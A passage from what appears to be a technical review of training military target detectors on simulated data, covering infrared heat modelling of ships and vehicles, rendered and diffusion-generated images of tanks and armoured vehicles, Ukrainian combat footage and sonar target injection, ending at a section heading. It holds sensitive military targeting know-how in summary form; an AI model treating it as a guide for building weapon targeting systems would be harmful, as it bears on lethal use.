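A simple calculation for a flat roof plate, with insulation underneath and no engine nearby, shows which inputs matter most. The air temperature is 30 °C, the wind blows at 3 metres per second and the sunlight delivers 700 watts per square metre. The plate absorbs 70 per cent of the sunlight and has an emissivity of 0.9, and the humid sky radiates like a surface at 15 °C. Using Packard and colleagues' simple formula for cooling by air, h = 5.7 + 3.8 × wind speed, the plate settles at about 48 °C. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

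| Change | Effect on the plate's temperature |
|---|---|
| Wind of 1 metre per second | +8 °C |
| Wind of 5 metres per second | −4 °C |
| Thin cloud that removes 30 per cent of the sunlight | −6 °C |
| Dry sky that radiates like a surface at −10 °C | −5 °C |
| Paint that absorbs 80 per cent of the sunlight | +3 °C |
| Air 1 °C warmer | +1 °C |

Wind and sunlight have the largest effects here, and both can change within minutes. Wind is harder to account for because it also varies over a few metres. A weather mast in an open field gives the wrong wind speed for a vehicle parked behind a barn. Dust and dew change how a surface absorbs and emits radiation, and weather records don't include how much of either is on a hull.

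These errors are large compared with the temperature differences a detector relies on. If a hull is at 22 °C and the grass behind it is at 20 °C, the vehicle looks slightly brighter than its background. A simulator that makes the hull 3 °C too cold shows the vehicle as slightly darker than the grass.

### Ships, metal boxes and barrels

In September 2001, a NATO task group on ship self-defence held a trial in Halifax, Canada, called SIMVEX (Ship Infrared Model Validation Experiment), to evaluate ShipIR, a program that predicts how a ship looks in infrared, and each country's methods for testing it. The organisers chose an unclassified ship, CFAV Quest, and gave every country the same complete computer model of it. According to *SIMVEX 2001 trial*, a report from Norway's defence research establishment (FFI), the Norwegian team brought two infrared cameras, a spectroradiometer to measure radiation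 at separate wavelengths, temperature-controlled reference sources and two weather stations. A GPS system sent the ship's position to the shore.

It is hard to trace a simulator's errors using a ship, because the funnel, the paint and the wind over the deck may all contribute to the same error. Researchers therefore also use a CUBI, a plain metal test object with flat faces and well-known thermal properties. Its faces point in different directions, so the sun heats them at different times of day. In *Infrared signature evolution of a CUBI*, van Iersel, van Eijk and colleagues (2015) placed one outdoors and compared each face's temperature with sunlight, air temperature and other conditions to find the strongest influences. They also estimated the temperatures from infrared camera images, which adds the errors of the camera and the air to those of the heat model.

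The NATO task group MSG-181, which reported in 2025, worked on recommended practice for physics-based infrared simulation. It ran a two-week field trial with CUBI targets in a humid subtropical climate, along with a matching virtual trial. Because the targets have a simple shape, an engineer can rule out a wrong 3D model when the two trials disagree, and look for the error in the weather data, the surface properties or the heat equations. A humid climate is also a demanding test of the terms for sky radiation and losses in the air, since both depend on water vapour.

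A two-week trial covers only about fourteen cycles of day and night, however, and neighbouring days tend to have similar weather. Good agreement would therefore be weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for a Norwegian winter, or for a tank's engine and exhaust, which a plain metal box does not have.

Packard and colleagues concentrated on the wind. They used measurements from August 2017, when researchers placed two barrels, one full of water and one empty, behind two concrete walls in a field near Hancock, Michigan. Instruments recorded wind, air temperature, sunlight and sky radiation every ten seconds for 15 hours, while sensors on the barrels recorded their surface temperatures.

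The team simulated the day twice. One simulation used the wind speed measured in the open everywhere, even behind the walls, and its barrels were consistently too cold. The other used a program called RapidFlow to calculate the airflow around the walls in cells about 5 centimetres wide, and its average error was smaller. The RapidFlow calculation took about a day on a standard computer, while a full airflow calculation would have taken about a week on a larger system. The cold barrels fit the roof-plate example, where using a wind of 3 metres per second instead of the true 1 metre per second makes the plate 8 °C too cold.

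Most of the study's authors work for ThermoAnalytics, which sells both programs. They tried various airflow settings on a day for which they already had measurements. This is not necessarily a flaw, because they chose the settings for plausible airflow and reasonable computing time, but predicting the temperatures at a new site before anyone had measured them would be a stronger test. The team compared only temperatures and did not simulate the reflections, blur and noise in a camera image.

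Such checks take time and money, and buyers cannot assume that a vendor has done them. *Use of remote sensing to validate electro-optic prediction models*, an SPIE article about a trial that lasted more than a year, warns that companies market many simulation tools as tested without sufficient validation. *Guidance on Valid of Mod Sim used in OT and LF Assess* (2014) requires a rigorous comparison of simulations with live data, where possible, before they are accredited for US operational tests.

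How accurate the temperatures must be depends on the use. A navy that wants to know how visible its frigate will be tomorrow evening needs the right temperature for that evening's weather. A laboratory that wants to train a detector needs images whose temperatures cover what the detector will meet, not a match to any particular evening, and it may be able to get them without solving the heat balance.

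### IRShips: 972,000 images with random temperatures

Cranfield University and the missile maker MBDA tried this with warships. In 2020 nobody had published a large set of longwave infrared images of military ships, because navies keep such images secret. Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues simulated one and released it as IRShips, which they describe in *Deep Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2020).

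They built detailed 3D models of nine classes of warship and one ferry. Each ship received nine different sets of surface temperatures, and a simulator of missile engagements then produced images from 360 directions, at three camera angles and ten distances between 1 and 10 kilometres:

10 ships × 9 sets of temperatures × 360 × 3 × 10 = 972,000 images

The program set surface temperatures at random instead of calculating them from a heat balance. For each ship, it picked a random average and spread, then drew a temperature for every surface from the resulting bell curve. A deck in full sun could therefore be colder than a shaded wall. The program also made the funnels about 40 °C hotter and warmed the antennas in half the cases. The team used real infrared recordings of ships to design these rules, and an established atmospheric model to calculate how much infrared radiation was lost in the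 air.

The original images show a ship on a flat sea under a uniform sky. During training, the program pasted in waves, clouds and backgrounds such as coastlines, wind turbines and icebergs. These came from ordinary photographs, converted to grey and rescaled to plausible infrared brightness.

In a doctoral thesis funded by MBDA, *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers*, Westlake (2021) tested what a detector could learn from this. The measured data were 940 infrared frames of a Belgian frigate leaving the naval base at Devonport in England. The scene was difficult, with a rocky shore and a buoy in front of the ship and buildings behind it. The frigate's class was not among the ten in IRShips.

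Westlake trained YOLOv3, a fast object detector that had already learned from civilian photographs, and reported the F-score, which combines precision and recall:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Training images | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ships, flat sea and uniform sky | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.198 |
| Same ships with pasted waves, clouds and backgrounds | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.818 |
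| As above, plus real photographs adjusted to look more like infrared | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.945 |

The large improvement in the second row came from changing the backgrounds, since the ships and their temperatures stayed the same. A detector trained only on images of ships against an empty sky has had no examples from which to learn the difference between a mast and a block of flats.

For the third row, Westlake downloaded 8,343 ordinary photographs of the ten ship classes. They needed no hand-drawn boxes because an extra part of the network learned only to classify the ship in each one. The photographs raised the best score significantly only after Westlake adjusted their brightness and contrast to match the infrared sequence.

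### How narrow the ship test was

The score of 0.945 comes from one ship in one harbour, recorded with one camera. The frigate moved slowly, so neighbouring frames were almost identical, and Westlake could label every tenth frame by hand and calculate the labels for the rest. The 940 frames therefore contain far less information than 940 separate encounters with ships would. They don't show how well the detector would work in fog, in a tropical port or among twenty fishing boats.

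The test sequence also influenced the result, because Westlake used its average brightness and contrast to adjust the photographs and picked the training round that scored best on it. The choice of round matters a great deal when training on simulated images alone, where the F-score peaked at 0.818 after 12 rounds and fell to 0.667 by round 20. An engineer with no measured images would not have known when to stop.

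The 2020 paper still suggests that the photographs help. It changed their brightness at random instead of matching it to the test, and the F-score on what appears to be the same recording was 0.96. With simulated images alone, the F-score was 0.42, about half the later figure for the same simulated ships. The thesis used a different training procedure, which included starting from civilian photographs. A low score therefore does not prove that the simulated images are poor, and an improvement need not come from better images.

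Finding the ship was also easier than identifying its class. The detector trained on simulated images never classified the frigate as a corvette or a ferry, but in 62 per cent of its detections it classified the ship as an Akizuki, a Japanese destroyer, and in 30 per cent as a Jiangkai II, a Chinese frigate. It could not have given the correct class, which was not on its list. A radar classifier makes the same kind of error when it labels a harvester as a tank. In an anti-ship missile, such an error could lead to an attack on an ally.

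IRShips is still useful. By the end of 2021, people in 20 countries had downloaded it more than 8,000 times. The detector's success shows that training on ships with random temperatures can be enough for it to find a ship of an unfamiliar class in a cluttered scene. Nobody in the project trained the same detector on ships with temperatures calculated from a proper heat balance, so the result does not show that random temperatures work as well.

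### Three grades of heat model

A French team, D'Acremont, Fablet and colleagues, had made a comparison closer to this in 2019, using midwave infrared images of ground vehicles. In *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems*, they trained classifiers on three sets of simulated images and tested them all on the same 40,000 images from real infrared videos.

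The simplest set used basic 3D models and ignored the flow of heat within surfaces, so a hot engine appeared as a flat, uniform patch. For the second set, the researchers refined the models and let heat spread through each surface according to its material, which gave smoother transitions. For the third, they kept the second set's scenes and vehicles but corrected the temperatures using real infrared images and measurements on real vehicles. All the sets varied viewing direction, weather and whether the engine was running.

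The researchers trained six classifiers on each set. They counted an *identification* as correct if the classifier named the exact vehicle, and a *recognition* as correct if it named the right category, such as tank or truck. Compared with training on the simplest set, training on the second set improved their own small network's identification by 6 per cent, and training on the third improved it by 15 per cent. Recognition improved by 11 and 18 per cent. The other classifiers also did better with the second and third sets than with the simplest.

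The step from the second set to the third is more informative than the step from the first to the second, which added more images and two vehicle types as well as better heat modelling. From the second to the third, the scenes stayed the same and the temperatures changed. Eleven of the twelve scores rose, and the other fell slightly. This is good evidence that more accurate temperatures can help a classifier trained entirely on simulated images.

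However, the paper reports only gains, so a reader cannot tell whether the best network identified half the real vehicles or nearly all of them. It also does not specify whether the images used to correct the temperatures showed the same individual vehicles as the test. If they did, the third set may have been tuned to those vehicles, much as matched 3D models inflated the radar results. The team also cut out each vehicle by hand before the test, so the classifiers did not have to find the vehicles themselves.

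A detector often puts its box slightly off-centre. D'Acremont and colleagues measured how this affects identification on simulated images, because these give the vehicle's exact position. Their network still identified over 80 per cent of the vehicles when the box was off by up to 30 per cent of its size, while the other networks did so only up to 10 per cent. On real images, the percentages could be lower.

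### Using explanations to change the images

*Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, a study by Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the US Army Research Laboratory, found a case where making one part of a simulated vehicle less realistic worked better, whereas the French result suggests making every part as realistic as possible. The study deals with vehicles that the measured training images show only from certain directions. To create this gap, the researchers used real midwave images of eight types of vehicle driving in circles, trained the detector on views close to two opposite directions, and tested it on views roughly at right angles to those.

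They filled the gap with images made in Unity, a game engine, using free 3D models from the internet. These images were not based on a heat balance either. The researchers set by hand how strongly each face of a model emitted and reflected infrared, until the brightness roughly matched the real images. They used only night-time images, because sunlight and reflections would have made the rendering harder.

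A detector trained on 9,000 real images scored an mAP of 0.900. Adding 9,000 simulated images raised this to 0.946, mainly because the detector mistook background for a vehicle less often. However, it confused some vehicles with each other slightly more often.

The researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an image contributes to a detector's answer. It covers random parts of the image, runs the detector again and records how the score for a given vehicle changes. After 1,000 repetitions, it can average the effect of each part and show the results as a map. They compared the maps for correct and incorrect answers to look for the cause of a confusion, then changed the 3D model accordingly.

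One of the detector's errors was to mistake a civilian SUV for the BTR-70, a Soviet-designed armoured personnel carrier. When it did so, it relied on the SUV's warm bonnet, which resembled the BTR-70's hot exhaust, whereas it relied more on the rear of the car when it identified the SUV correctly. The simulated SUV was shinier than the real one, so the researchers made its surface duller, and the number of these errors fell from 57 to 24.

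In the other confusion, the detector mistook the hot engine panel at the back of the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft vehicle, for the BTR-70's exhaust. The researchers made the simulated engine much darker, and therefore colder, than the real one. This removed the bright spot from the simulated images, so the detector had to learn other features of the vehicle. Each change alone raised the mAP to 0.957, and both together raised it to 0.961.

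The altered ZSU-23-4 simulation would have failed a check against thermometer readings, yet it produced a better training image. This does not contradict the French result, because the British and American detector also trained on real images, which showed the engine at its true temperature. The simulated images could therefore correct a flaw in what the detector had learned without having to teach it what the vehicle looks like. A detector trained only on simulated images has no real ones to offset their errors.

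The extra gain of 0.015 is small and may be partly specific to the test images. According to the paper, the researchers calculated the explanations on those images, so the images influenced which changes they made. Averaging the scores over four training runs makes pure chance less likely, but a fair estimate would need images that had not influenced the changes. With the largest of three detectors, making the SUV more realistic raised the mAP from 0.896 to 0.916, while both changes together raised it only to 0.907. The researchers had chosen the changes for the smallest detector, and the best changes may differ between networks.

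Public data now make this kind of work easier to repeat. Vanstone (2023), in *Synthetically generated image dataset for military relevant machine learning experiments*, released simulated infrared images to accompany an existing public set of real ones, so that university researchers can train on the simulated images and test on the real ones. A useful next experiment would train the same detector three times on the same vehicles and backgrounds, with temperatures calculated from a heat balance, drawn at random as in IRShips, or set by hand. If all three versions did equally well on real images taken by day and by night, laboratories could skip much of the heat simulation when they make training data, though they would still need it to predict how visible their own ships and vehicles are.

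## Camera images: detecting military vehicles with rendered and generated pictures

An ordinary camera records reflected light, so simulating its images requires no heat-balance or radar calculations, and free 3D software can render a convincing tank. Real pictures are also easier to find than infrared or radar recordings. Journalists, soldiers and enthusiasts have posted photographs of most military vehicles online, so a laboratory can collect a test set without asking a ministry for secret recordings. However, these photographs look little like the view from a drone, so a good score on them is limited evidence that a detector will work on drone images.

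The Dutch laboratory TNO has tested its vehicle detectors on such photographs since 2023. It trained the first detectors on rendered images, and in 2026 it compared rendered images with ones generated by a diffusion model.

### Rendering a vehicle in front of a photograph

TNO's renderer, built with the free program Blender, places a 3D model of a vehicle inside a large sphere lined with a 360-degree photograph of a real place. The photograph records how bright the sun and sky were, so light falls on the vehicle from the right direction. A virtual camera then takes pictures from many viewpoints. Because the photograph is always in the background, a bush or wall in it cannot hide part of the vehicle. For a project with only 420 labelled real images, Berndt, a data scientist at the defence software company Systematic, describes a program that instead puts the vehicles into full 3D landscapes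 and tilts each one to fit the ground.

In *The effect of simulation variety* (2023), Eker, Heslinga and colleagues used TNO's method to find out which kinds of variation matter. They rendered 800 images of each of four vehicles: the Fennek scout car, the Boxer armoured personnel carrier, the Panzerhaubitze 2000 howitzer and a DAF truck. Then they made new training sets, each with less variation in one respect.

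| Factor | Full set | Reduced set |
|---|---|---|
| Images per vehicle | 800 | 100 |
| Background scenes | 100 | 4 |
| Distance to the camera | 10 to 100 metres | 3 fixed distances |
| Orientation | any direction | 4 directions |
| Tilt | small random tilts | none |
| Vehicle subtypes | up to 7 | 1 |
| Textures, such as paint | 3 or 4 | 1 |
| Configuration of the model | half standard, half random | standard |

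The detector trained on the full set scored an mAP of about 0.76 on real photographs, or 0.95 if a predicted box had to overlap the true one by only half. Every reduction of the training set lowered the score. The results with a single subtype varied most from run to run, probably because some of the 3D models were better than others.

TNO treated the size of each loss as a measure of the factor's importance. This is a reasonable rough guide to what a laboratory should build next, but it doesn't rank the factors fairly, because going from 100 backgrounds to 4 is a much bigger change than going from three textures to one. The experiment also doesn't show whether a lot of variation in one factor can compensate for too little in another.

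### Fifteen vehicles and a few real photographs

In *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*, Heslinga, Eker and colleagues (2024) used 15 vehicle types, a harder task than telling a scout car from a howitzer. The types included the Leopard, Abrams and T-90 tanks, three howitzers and four armoured personnel carriers. They collected 959 photographs from the internet and kept 449 for the test, 21 to 50 for each type. For training, they rendered 12,000 images with full variation and another 12,000 with little variation, and added 2, 8 or 24 real photographs of each type.

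They trained two detectors, Mask R-CNN and Grounding DINO. Mask R-CNN is an established design, already trained on everyday photographs. Grounding DINO is a *foundation model*, a large network trained on a huge and varied set of data, in this case pictures with text. The table gives the mAP on the 449 test photographs, averaged over three runs.

| Training images | Mask R-CNN | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
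| Rendered, little variation | 0.192 | 0.233 |
| Rendered, full variation | 0.338 | 0.337 |
| 2 real per type | 0.272 | 0.237 |
| 2 real + rendered, little variation | 0.406 | 0.445 |
| 2 real + rendered, full variation | 0.559 | 0.529 |
| 8 real per type | 0.554 | 0.640 |
| 8 real + rendered, little variation | 0.629 | 0.746 |
| 8 real + rendered, full variation | 0.691 | 0.802 |
| 24 real per type | 0.722 | 0.856 |
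| 24 real + rendered, little variation | 0.721 | 0.884 |
| 24 real + rendered, full variation | 0.762 | 0.901 |

Heslinga and colleagues considered 0.338 too low for practical use. Adding two photographs of each type, 30 in total, raised Mask R-CNN's score to 0.559. Eight photographs of each type gave almost exactly the same score without any rendered images, so for this detector the 12,000 rendered images helped about as much as 90 more photographs. If those photographs exist, collecting and labelling them is probably cheaper than building a renderer, but there may be only two photographs of a new vehicle that has appeared at a single parade.

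With 24 photographs of each type, adding the rendered images raised Mask R-CNN's score by 0.040, while switching to Grounding DINO raised the score by 0.134. With only two photographs and no rendered images, Grounding DINO did slightly worse than Mask R-CNN.

Some of the results behind these averages were poor. With two photographs of each type, adding rendered images raised Mask R-CNN's accuracy on the Leopard from 3 to 26 per cent, so it still missed or misnamed about three quarters of the Leopards. Which types it got wrong depended on which photographs it had trained on.

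### Why a few photographs help so much

Two real photographs can correct mistakes that a network has learned from rendered images, though they are too few to teach it what a Leopard tank looks like from every side. For example, if the edges of rendered vehicles are always slightly sharper than the photographic background, a detector can learn to find vehicles by their sharp edges, which fails on real photographs. Training on even a few real examples penalises this shortcut.

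*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by TNO and the Swedish defence research agency FOI, suggests this explanation and cites evidence that fits it. Detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine edges and textures into whole objects. A few photographs may be enough to adjust those combinations, whereas relearning how to detect edges would take many more. The review leaves the question open.

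Training also gave the photographs a lot of weight because Heslinga and colleagues mixed real and rendered images in equal numbers. When they had two photographs of a vehicle, they used each one 400 times for every 800 rendered images.

The real training photographs may also have raised the score because they came from the same internet collection as the test photographs, and so showed the detector how people tend to photograph army vehicles. Adding two drone frames of each type instead, and testing on the internet photographs again, could separate the two effects. If the score rose just as much, the real images would mainly be correcting shortcuts, but if it hardly rose, the detector would mostly have been adapting to one style of picture.

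In *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues at TNO also examined how the trained detector represented images internally. They took the Mask R-CNN trained on rendered images and 24 photographs of each type, and extracted the numbers it calculates for an image shortly before it draws boxes. They then plotted the images using t-SNE, which places images with similar numbers close together on a flat map. The real and rendered images formed clearly separate groups, even though this detector scored 0.762 on real photographs.

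These two findings are compatible. For example, one of the numbers might depend on whether an image looks rendered and another on the length of the gun barrel. The first would separate the groups on the map, while the detector could use the second to tell a howitzer from a truck in both groups. A gap on such a map is therefore poor evidence that the rendered images are useless. The simulated and measured radar images in SAMPLE also formed separate groups, but in that case a network trained only on simulated images did badly.

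The separation could also mean that the detector learned partly different rules for the two kinds of image, since it had labelled examples of both. The rules must have overlapped somewhat, because the rendered images improved the score on real ones. But with 24 photographs of each type the improvement was only 0.040, so perhaps little carried over.

### Variation or realism

In *domain randomisation*, the engineer varies the simulated lighting, textures, backgrounds and poses so widely, sometimes beyond what is realistic, that real images should be just one more variation for the detector. The random ship temperatures in IRShips and the random ground in the French radar work follow the same idea.

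Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies found increasing variation more effective than increasing visual realism. They also describe an easily overlooked flaw in rendered pictures. Fine detail varies less in them than in photographs, probably because their textures are more uniform. Randomly changing the strength of the fine detail during training made detectors work significantly better on real images.

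The review, which contains no new experiments, contrasts such methods with *alignment*, which trains a network to represent images from different sources in the same way. Alignment is harder for detectors than for classifiers because a vehicle often fills only a small part of the picture, so comparing whole images mostly means comparing backgrounds. A newer form of alignment leaves the network unchanged and uses a diffusion model to repaint each incoming picture in the style of the training images. Before using this on a battlefield, users would have to check that the repainting never removes a vehicle or turns it into another type.

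Variation may not matter more than realism when the vehicles look alike. TNO's score was much lower with fifteen vehicles, some of them similar, than with four distinct ones. Heslinga and colleagues think a likely reason is that the 3D models lack the small details that distinguish the types, which more backgrounds would not add. Laboratories also rarely have equally good models of every vehicle, a problem Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) studied. They found that simplifying the models lowered accuracy but also reduced the detector's bias between types.

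Hofmeijer and colleagues also acknowledge that variation cannot guarantee success in the field, since it covers only what somebody thought to vary.

### Generating pictures with a diffusion model

A renderer needs a 3D model of every vehicle it depicts. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden et al., 2026) tested whether a laboratory with only a few photographs of a vehicle could generate training images without a 3D model. It used the diffusion model FLUX, which can generate a generic armoured car but was trained on too few military pictures to generate a Fennek reliably.

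The researchers therefore trained a small add-on to FLUX for each of the 15 vehicle types, using either 8 or 24 of the photographs from the 2024 study. The method, called LoRA, leaves the original network unchanged and adjusts only the added parameters. A second AI model wrote a caption for each photograph so that the add-on could learn to distinguish the vehicle from dust, forest or evening light. GPT-4 then wrote new descriptions in the same style, and FLUX turned them into 150 pictures of each type.

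The generated pictures often did not match the requested viewpoint. One description specified a Boxer seen from the front and to one side, partly hidden behind boulders, but the picture did not match it. FLUX tended to show vehicles from the front or slightly from the side, regardless of the description.

To fix the viewpoint problem, the team rendered 3D models from many directions and reduced each rendering to a line drawing. ControlNet, an addition to diffusion models, made FLUX follow the lines while it filled in paint, light and surroundings. This solved the problem but required 3D models again.

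The team trained RF-DETR, a recent detector, on different mixtures of images and tested it on the same 449 photographs as in 2024. For the mAP in the table, a detection is correct only if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Training images | 8 photographs per type | 24 photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.629 | 0.831 |
| Generated | 0.488 | 0.577 |
| Generated from line drawings | 0.529 | 0.558 |
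| Photographs + generated | 0.709 | 0.859 |
| Photographs + generated from line drawings | 0.760 | 0.882 |
| Photographs + rendered | 0.778 | 0.879 |
| Photographs + rendered + generated | 0.791 | 0.884 |
| Photographs + rendered + generated from line drawings | 0.827 | 0.893 |

A detector trained only on rendered images scored 0.266, well below one trained only on generated images. But adding rendered images to eight photographs of each vehicle type raised the score by 0.149, while adding generated images raised it by only 0.080. A likely reason is that the 3D models contain information the photographs lack, such as how each vehicle looks from behind. The generator learned about each vehicle from the same eight photographs as the detector, so it mostly adds new surroundings and lighting. That also explains why training on the generated images was worse than training on the photographs they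 were made from.

The bottom row is the most relevant to a laboratory that already has a renderer. With eight photographs of each type, turning renderings into line drawings and generating pictures from those drawings raised the score from 0.778 to 0.827. With 24 photographs of each type, the scores of most mixtures are too close to rank after three runs.

None of these scores beats the best result from 2024. At the same overlap threshold, Grounding DINO reached 0.947 with 24 photographs and 800 rendered images of each type. The detectors and the number of rendered images differ, so the 2026 study is more useful for comparing kinds of training image than for measuring how good detection has become.

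The low-data setting was also less strict than it looks, because the team used another 150 labelled photographs, ten of each type, to monitor training and select the best version of each detector. A laboratory with only eight photographs of a vehicle would have to set some of them aside for this or guess when to stop training. The choice of stopping point made a large difference in the infrared ship experiments.

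### Control, labels and missing guns

An engineer who finds that a detector fails on vehicles seen from behind can render a thousand rear views at a chosen distance. Giving an image generator a written description offers much less control, as the Boxer example shows, but the generator produces smoke, dust and mud without anyone having to model them.

Rendered pictures come with labels, and pictures made from line drawings can reuse the boxes of the original renderings. For pictures made from descriptions alone, Fokkinga and colleagues had to find the vehicles afterwards. They ran Grounding DINO with the prompt "military vehicle" and kept only the box with the highest confidence. They took the vehicle type from the add-on that had produced the picture. The boxes looked right on inspection, but one box is not enough for a picture with two vehicles. The description of the Boxer also mentioned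 a passing support truck. If FLUX drew that truck, training would have taught the detector to treat it as background, although trucks were among the vehicles it had to find.

A wrong vehicle type is harder to notice. If the Leopard add-on produces a tank with an Abrams turret, the picture is still labelled "Leopard", and only someone who knows both tanks will spot the mistake.

For *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition*, Felter, Sustaita and Starling (2024) at the US Military Academy at West Point generated tank pictures with Stable Diffusion, an earlier diffusion model. They checked the pictures by hand and threw out the obvious failures, but kept some tanks without a main gun because flawless pictures were too hard to obtain. The missing gun matters little if a detector only has to find tanks, but a detector that has to distinguish a tank from a troop carrier on the same chassis needs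 training pictures that show the gun.

Rendered vehicles have errors too, but these repeat across images. If a 3D model is missing an antenna, the antenna is missing from all 800 images, so the detector can learn its absence as a feature of that vehicle type. A generator's mistakes probably vary more from picture to picture, and some may cancel out during training. None of these studies measured which kind of error does more harm.

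### Photographs from the internet and frames from a drone

All the TNO scores above come from internet photographs, mostly close-ups. According to Fokkinga and colleagues, the vehicles are typically large and easy to find, so the remaining difficulty is identifying their type.

Recognising a tank from a drone is harder than recognising one in internet photographs. If the drone's camera produces an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 40-degree field of view, a seven-metre tank hull seen from the side is about 370 pixels long at 50 metres and about 18 at one kilometre. At that size, the details that distinguish a Leopard from a T-90 have largely disappeared. Under fire, the picture may also be blurred or full of smoke, and the crew will have tried to hide the vehicle. A score of 0.90 on internet photographs therefore gives almost no indication of how often a drone would find and correctly name a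 tank.

The test photographs may even favour the wrong training method. Fokkinga and colleagues suspect that FLUX's tendency to generate close-up frontal views matched their test photographs, and that the more varied views from line drawings made the training images less like them. The ranking could be reversed for images from a drone, which show vehicles from above. A laboratory should therefore choose its training method using images from the sensor it plans to use, even if it can only obtain a few dozen.

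The West Point study came closer to this. Its 183 test images were drone-style pictures, mostly from the war in Ukraine, and its small detector only had to find tanks. Felter and colleagues trained the detector on 508 real images mixed with either 1,254 game-engine frames or 810 generated pictures. The two mixtures scored 0.700 and 0.719, about 10 per cent better than real images alone. These scores are too close to rank the two kinds of picture, especially since the generated ones did better on a second set of real images and the game-engine ones did better on the final test.

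The order of training mattered more. Mixing real and synthetic images worked best, and training on synthetic images before real ones worked nearly as well. Training on real images first brought no significant improvement, presumably because the detector ended up adapted to the synthetic style.

Even this test covers only one war, and the real training images came from the same public collections as the test images, so it doesn't show how the detector would perform in another country or against vehicles with new camouflage.

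### Combat footage from Ukraine

Some developers now have access to far more pictures of real combat. In March 2026, Ukraine's defence minister announced that allies could use the country's battlefield data to train drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The main collection, on the defence ministry's Avengers Labs platform, holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most of them come from DELTA, the software that Ukrainian forces use to follow the battle. The data comes from both daylight cameras and infrared sensors, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*.

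Germany agreed on access to data from DELTA in April 2026, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Britain became the first foreign partner of Avengers Labs itself in August. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, and that the companies must work inside a secure system from which they cannot download the dataset. Ukraine also removes identifying information and delays the release of the data to protect its soldiers. Denmark reached an agreement in November that lets its forces train models on the 5 million frames, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Denmark gains access to Ukraine’s Avengers Labs AI platform* (2026).

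Ukrainian drone video is also available commercially. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence offers half a million hours of it. As with the frigate recording, neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, so the archive is less varied than one might expect from its length.

This footage should greatly reduce the need for synthetic images of the vehicles and conditions it covers well. In TNO's experiment, rendered images raised Mask R-CNN's score by 0.287 with two photographs of each type, by 0.137 with eight and by 0.040 with 24. With thousands of varied real frames of a vehicle, the benefit could well be close to zero.

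But the public descriptions of the footage list broad categories such as "tanks" and "artillery", and a detector cannot learn to distinguish a T-90 from a Leopard if both are labelled "tank". Drones recorded much of the footage, so it may be a poor match for the view from an armoured vehicle. Vehicle types that have not been used in the fighting in Ukraine are missing. Companies that want to mix the frames with their own rendered images would have to bring those images into the secure system, and outside researchers cannot repeat the companies' experiments.

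The Ukrainian ministry reports that a system trained on millions of real frames finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, so training on real images has not solved detection there either. The system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't explain how it counted the total number of targets. If it counted only those that a person or the software noticed, the true share is lower.

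The combat footage may be most valuable to the alliance as a test of synthetic training data. A developer could train one detector on rendered images and a few photographs, train another on combat footage, and run both on frames from later months and other parts of the front. The difference in performance would show how much a force loses when it has to rely on synthetic images for a vehicle that nobody has filmed in battle.

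## Sonar: simulated objects placed in measured and modelled seas

Sonar finds underwater objects by sending out sound and recording the echoes. Survey vehicles record large areas of seabed on every trip, but hardly any of the recordings show a mine. *A Comparison of Data Augmentation Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Moore, Vetaw and Malof, 2026) used 1,660 small sonar images of targets and 35,661 of *clutter*, meaning rocks and other things that return a noticeable echo. The dataset in Thales' *Evaluating Synthetic Data's Effectiveness* (2025) was even more uneven, with 28 real images with the target and 1,248 without it.

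Bouwman, Ecclestone and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic side-scan sonar data for detecting mine-like contacts*, give four reasons for the shortage of training data. Navies come across few mines, and usually only one at a time. Sonars have improved so much that older recordings are less useful for training. Details of current sonars and mines are also classified.

Because the sea is well recorded, a laboratory can keep the measured background and simulate only the object. In *target injection*, a program calculates the object's echo and adds it to a real recording. FFI used the method for submarines in 2015. In *A hybrid recorded-synthetic sonar data set for validation of ASW classification algorithms*, Hjelmervik, Berg and colleagues started with recordings from coastal waters that contained many false alarms and no submarine. They added synthetic submarine echoes and trained classifiers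 on six features of each echo. The false alarms were real, so the test gives a fair idea of how often a classifier would raise one off that coast. It is much weaker evidence of how many submarines the classifier would find, because every submarine echo came from a model.

### Why an echo changes from sea to sea

Sound reaches a distant object by several routes. One is direct, and others bounce off the surface or the seabed, so the receiver records several overlapping copies of the echo. If the sound travels in straight lines, the route with one bounce off the seabed is longer than the direct one by

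extra distance = √(R² + (2D − s − t)²) − √(R² + (t − s)²)

where R is the horizontal distance, D the water depth, s the depth of the sonar and t the depth of the object. For a sonar at 25 metres and an object at 50 metres, 5 kilometres apart, the extra distance is 1.5 metres in water 100 metres deep. Sound covers that in a thousandth of a second, so the two copies merge. In water 2,000 metres deep, the second copy arrives 0.9 seconds after the first and is easy to separate.

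The routes also bend, because sound travels more slowly in cold water and turns towards it. When the sun warms the surface, sound bends down towards the seabed. Soft clay absorbs much of the sound that hits it, while sand reflects more, adding more copies to the echo. The same submarine can therefore produce different echo patterns in March and August, and a classifier trained on data from only one of those months may not recognise it in the other.

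### Two dummy munitions in real seabed data

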